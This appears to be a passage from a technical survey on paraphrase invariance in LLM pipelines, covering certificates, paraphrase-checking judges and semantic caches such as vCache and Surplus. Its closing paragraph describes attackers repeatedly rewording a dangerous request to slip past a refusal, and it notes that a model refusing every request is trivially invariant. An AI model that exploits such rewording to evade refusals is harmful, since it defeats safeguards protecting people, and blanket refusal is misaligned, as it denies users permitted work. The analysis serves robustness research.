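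Even if a system's first answer is invariant to the order of a list, the right reply to a follow-up question may depend on that order. Suppose a system sorts a user's list of planets alphabetically and answers "Mercury", and the user then asks, "Why not the first one?" The user means the first planet they typed. A system that remembers only the sorted list may discuss the wrong planet, so it has to keep the original order too.

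Approximate invariance weakens as components accumulate, because their Lipschitz constants multiply. If each of the five components after the first can double a difference in its input, a difference of 0.01 in the first component's output can grow to 0.32.

### Updates and judges

A proof about an architecture holds for all weights, so it still holds after retraining. The guarantee from canonicalization holds even if the model is replaced. Statistical certificates and lists of certified substitutions apply only to the system tested, so a new version of the model voids them. A new system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) also voids them, because it changes every input. Even if the system stays the same, a statistical certificate stops being informative when people phrase their requests differently. Repeating the 300 tests restores the bound, but users can do this only if they know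 that something has changed.

Every guarantee also depends on someone's judgment of which texts mean the same. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes this judgment explicit by taking a list of meaning-preserving edits as an input. The proof covers only the calculation of how far those edits move a text's embedding. Adding an edit to the list can weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it, so a developer can get a stronger-looking certificate by listing fewer edits.

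Automatic paraphrases can be wrong in subtle ways. *FormInv* (2026) gives an example in which a machine paraphrased a theorem about division as saying that a number a "divides m+n exactly when it divides each summand". A proof in Lean shows that this paraphrase is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. To catch such errors, *FormInv* discards a paraphrase if at least six of nine language models reject it. On average, the models rejected about 87.5% of 11 paraphrases known to be bad, and from this the paper calculates that the panel would reject 98.2%. That calculation assumes the models' errors are independent, although the paper cites evidence that they are correlated. If all nine models always made the same mistakes, the panel would do no better than one model.

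The judge's errors carry over into statistical certificates. If the judge misses a random 10% of violations, 300 tests with no detected violations limit the true rate to 1.1% instead of 0.99%. If it always misses one kind of violation, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

### Treating paraphrases as one prompt

Semantic caches are a practical example of systems that automatically treat two prompts as equivalent. A semantic cache stores earlier prompts with their replies. When a new prompt arrives, the cache finds the stored prompt with the most similar embedding and returns its reply if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Someone who asks "What is the capital of Canada?" can get the stored reply to "Which city is Canada's capital?" without the system running the model.

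Semantic caching resembles canonicalization, but the standard form is whichever similar prompt arrived first, and similarity doesn't guarantee that two prompts have the same answer. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, note that "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" can score as highly similar. In their tests, caches with loose similarity thresholds returned wrong answers to 11–34% of requests, though a human check suggested that errors in the benchmarks' labels inflate these figures.

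Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, let the operator set a maximum error rate δ. If a stored reply is right with probability c, and the system runs the model anyway with probability τ, the overall chance of a right reply is τ + (1 − τ)c. Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives

τ ≥ (1 − δ − c)/(1 − c).

With δ = 0.02 and c = 0.95, τ must be at least 0.6. At τ = 0.6, the cache answers 40% of such requests and is wrong on 5% of those, which is 2% of all such requests.

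Because c is unknown, vCache estimates it separately for each stored prompt. It fits an S-shaped curve to past cases, relating similarity to the chance of a correct reply, and uses a pessimistic value from the curve. The theorem that errors stay below δ assumes that the curve has the right shape and that prompts are independent draws from one distribution. In the original experiments, vCache always stayed within its error limit and returned up to 12.5 times as many cached replies as a fixed threshold did.

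Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache is usually too cautious. On three streams of requests in random order, it made only 12–55% of the errors it was allowed, largely because many stored prompts had too few past cases to justify reuse, but it exceeded the limit in one of 15 combinations of stream and limit. A simpler method, which set one threshold using the first tenth of a stream, made 11 to 13 times the allowed number of errors when the topics arrived one after another instead of mixed together.

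The paper's own system, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. It runs the model on a random fraction φ of the requests it would otherwise answer from the cache, and checks whether the stored reply would have been right. If φ is 5%, it estimates that it served 19 errors for each one it caught. This estimate is unbiased even when the stream of requests changes, so the system can tighten its rules when errors accumulate. But an unbiased estimate can still be too low by chance, so the 15 successes don't prove that Surplus will always stay within the limit.

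In all this work on caches, a reply counts as correct if it matches what the model would have said or belongs to a prompt labelled as equivalent. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache and compared its cached replies with the true answers. Between 62% and 92% of the cached replies were wrong, because the model was right on only 8–38% of the questions and the cache reproduced its mistakes.

### Constant answers

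A model that answers "Mars" to every prompt satisfies the exact guarantee, passes every certificate, and shows no violations in any number of tests. A model that refuses every request is also invariant, as is one that explains how to make a poison however the user words the request.

If a model is invariant, a tester who has checked its answer to one wording can apply the result to other wordings. Suppose the rewrites preserve the right answer and the violation rate is below 1%. Then at least 99% of randomly drawn rewrites get the same answer as the original, so those answers are correct if the original answer is correct and wrong otherwise.

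Even the favourable case may not be enough for safety, because attackers choose their wording and can keep trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request but 1% of rewrites get past the refusal, an attacker who tries 200 independent rewrites has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.
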